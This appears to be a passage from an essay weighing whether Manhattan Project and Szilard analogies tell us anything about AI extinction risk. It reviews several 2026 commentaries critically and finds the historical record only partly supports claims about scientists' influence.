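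The story of Fermi's 10% is also popular with people who fear AI. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* retells it on the website of a book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone. The story is a good reply to someone who calls a 10% chance of extinction remote, but it does not help determine whether the chance is 10%. Rutherford's "moonshine" remark does not either, since eminent scientists have also been right to dismiss ideas.

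Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, read a history of the bomb to find out why physicists kept going, and found their reasons "eerily similar" to those of AI developers. He concludes that people will almost certainly build superintelligence if they can. But the physicists were working during a war with government funding, and one weapons project is not enough evidence for such a strong conclusion. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, objects that such comparisons are secretly comforting, because everyone knows that the nuclear arms race did not end in nuclear war.

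Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes that scientists have considerable influence, and with it a profound responsibility. The historical record only partly supports this. Szilard helped persuade Roosevelt to pursue the bomb in 1939, when few others understood it. By the summer of 1945 the army had the bomb and no longer needed his help, and his petition to Truman changed nothing.
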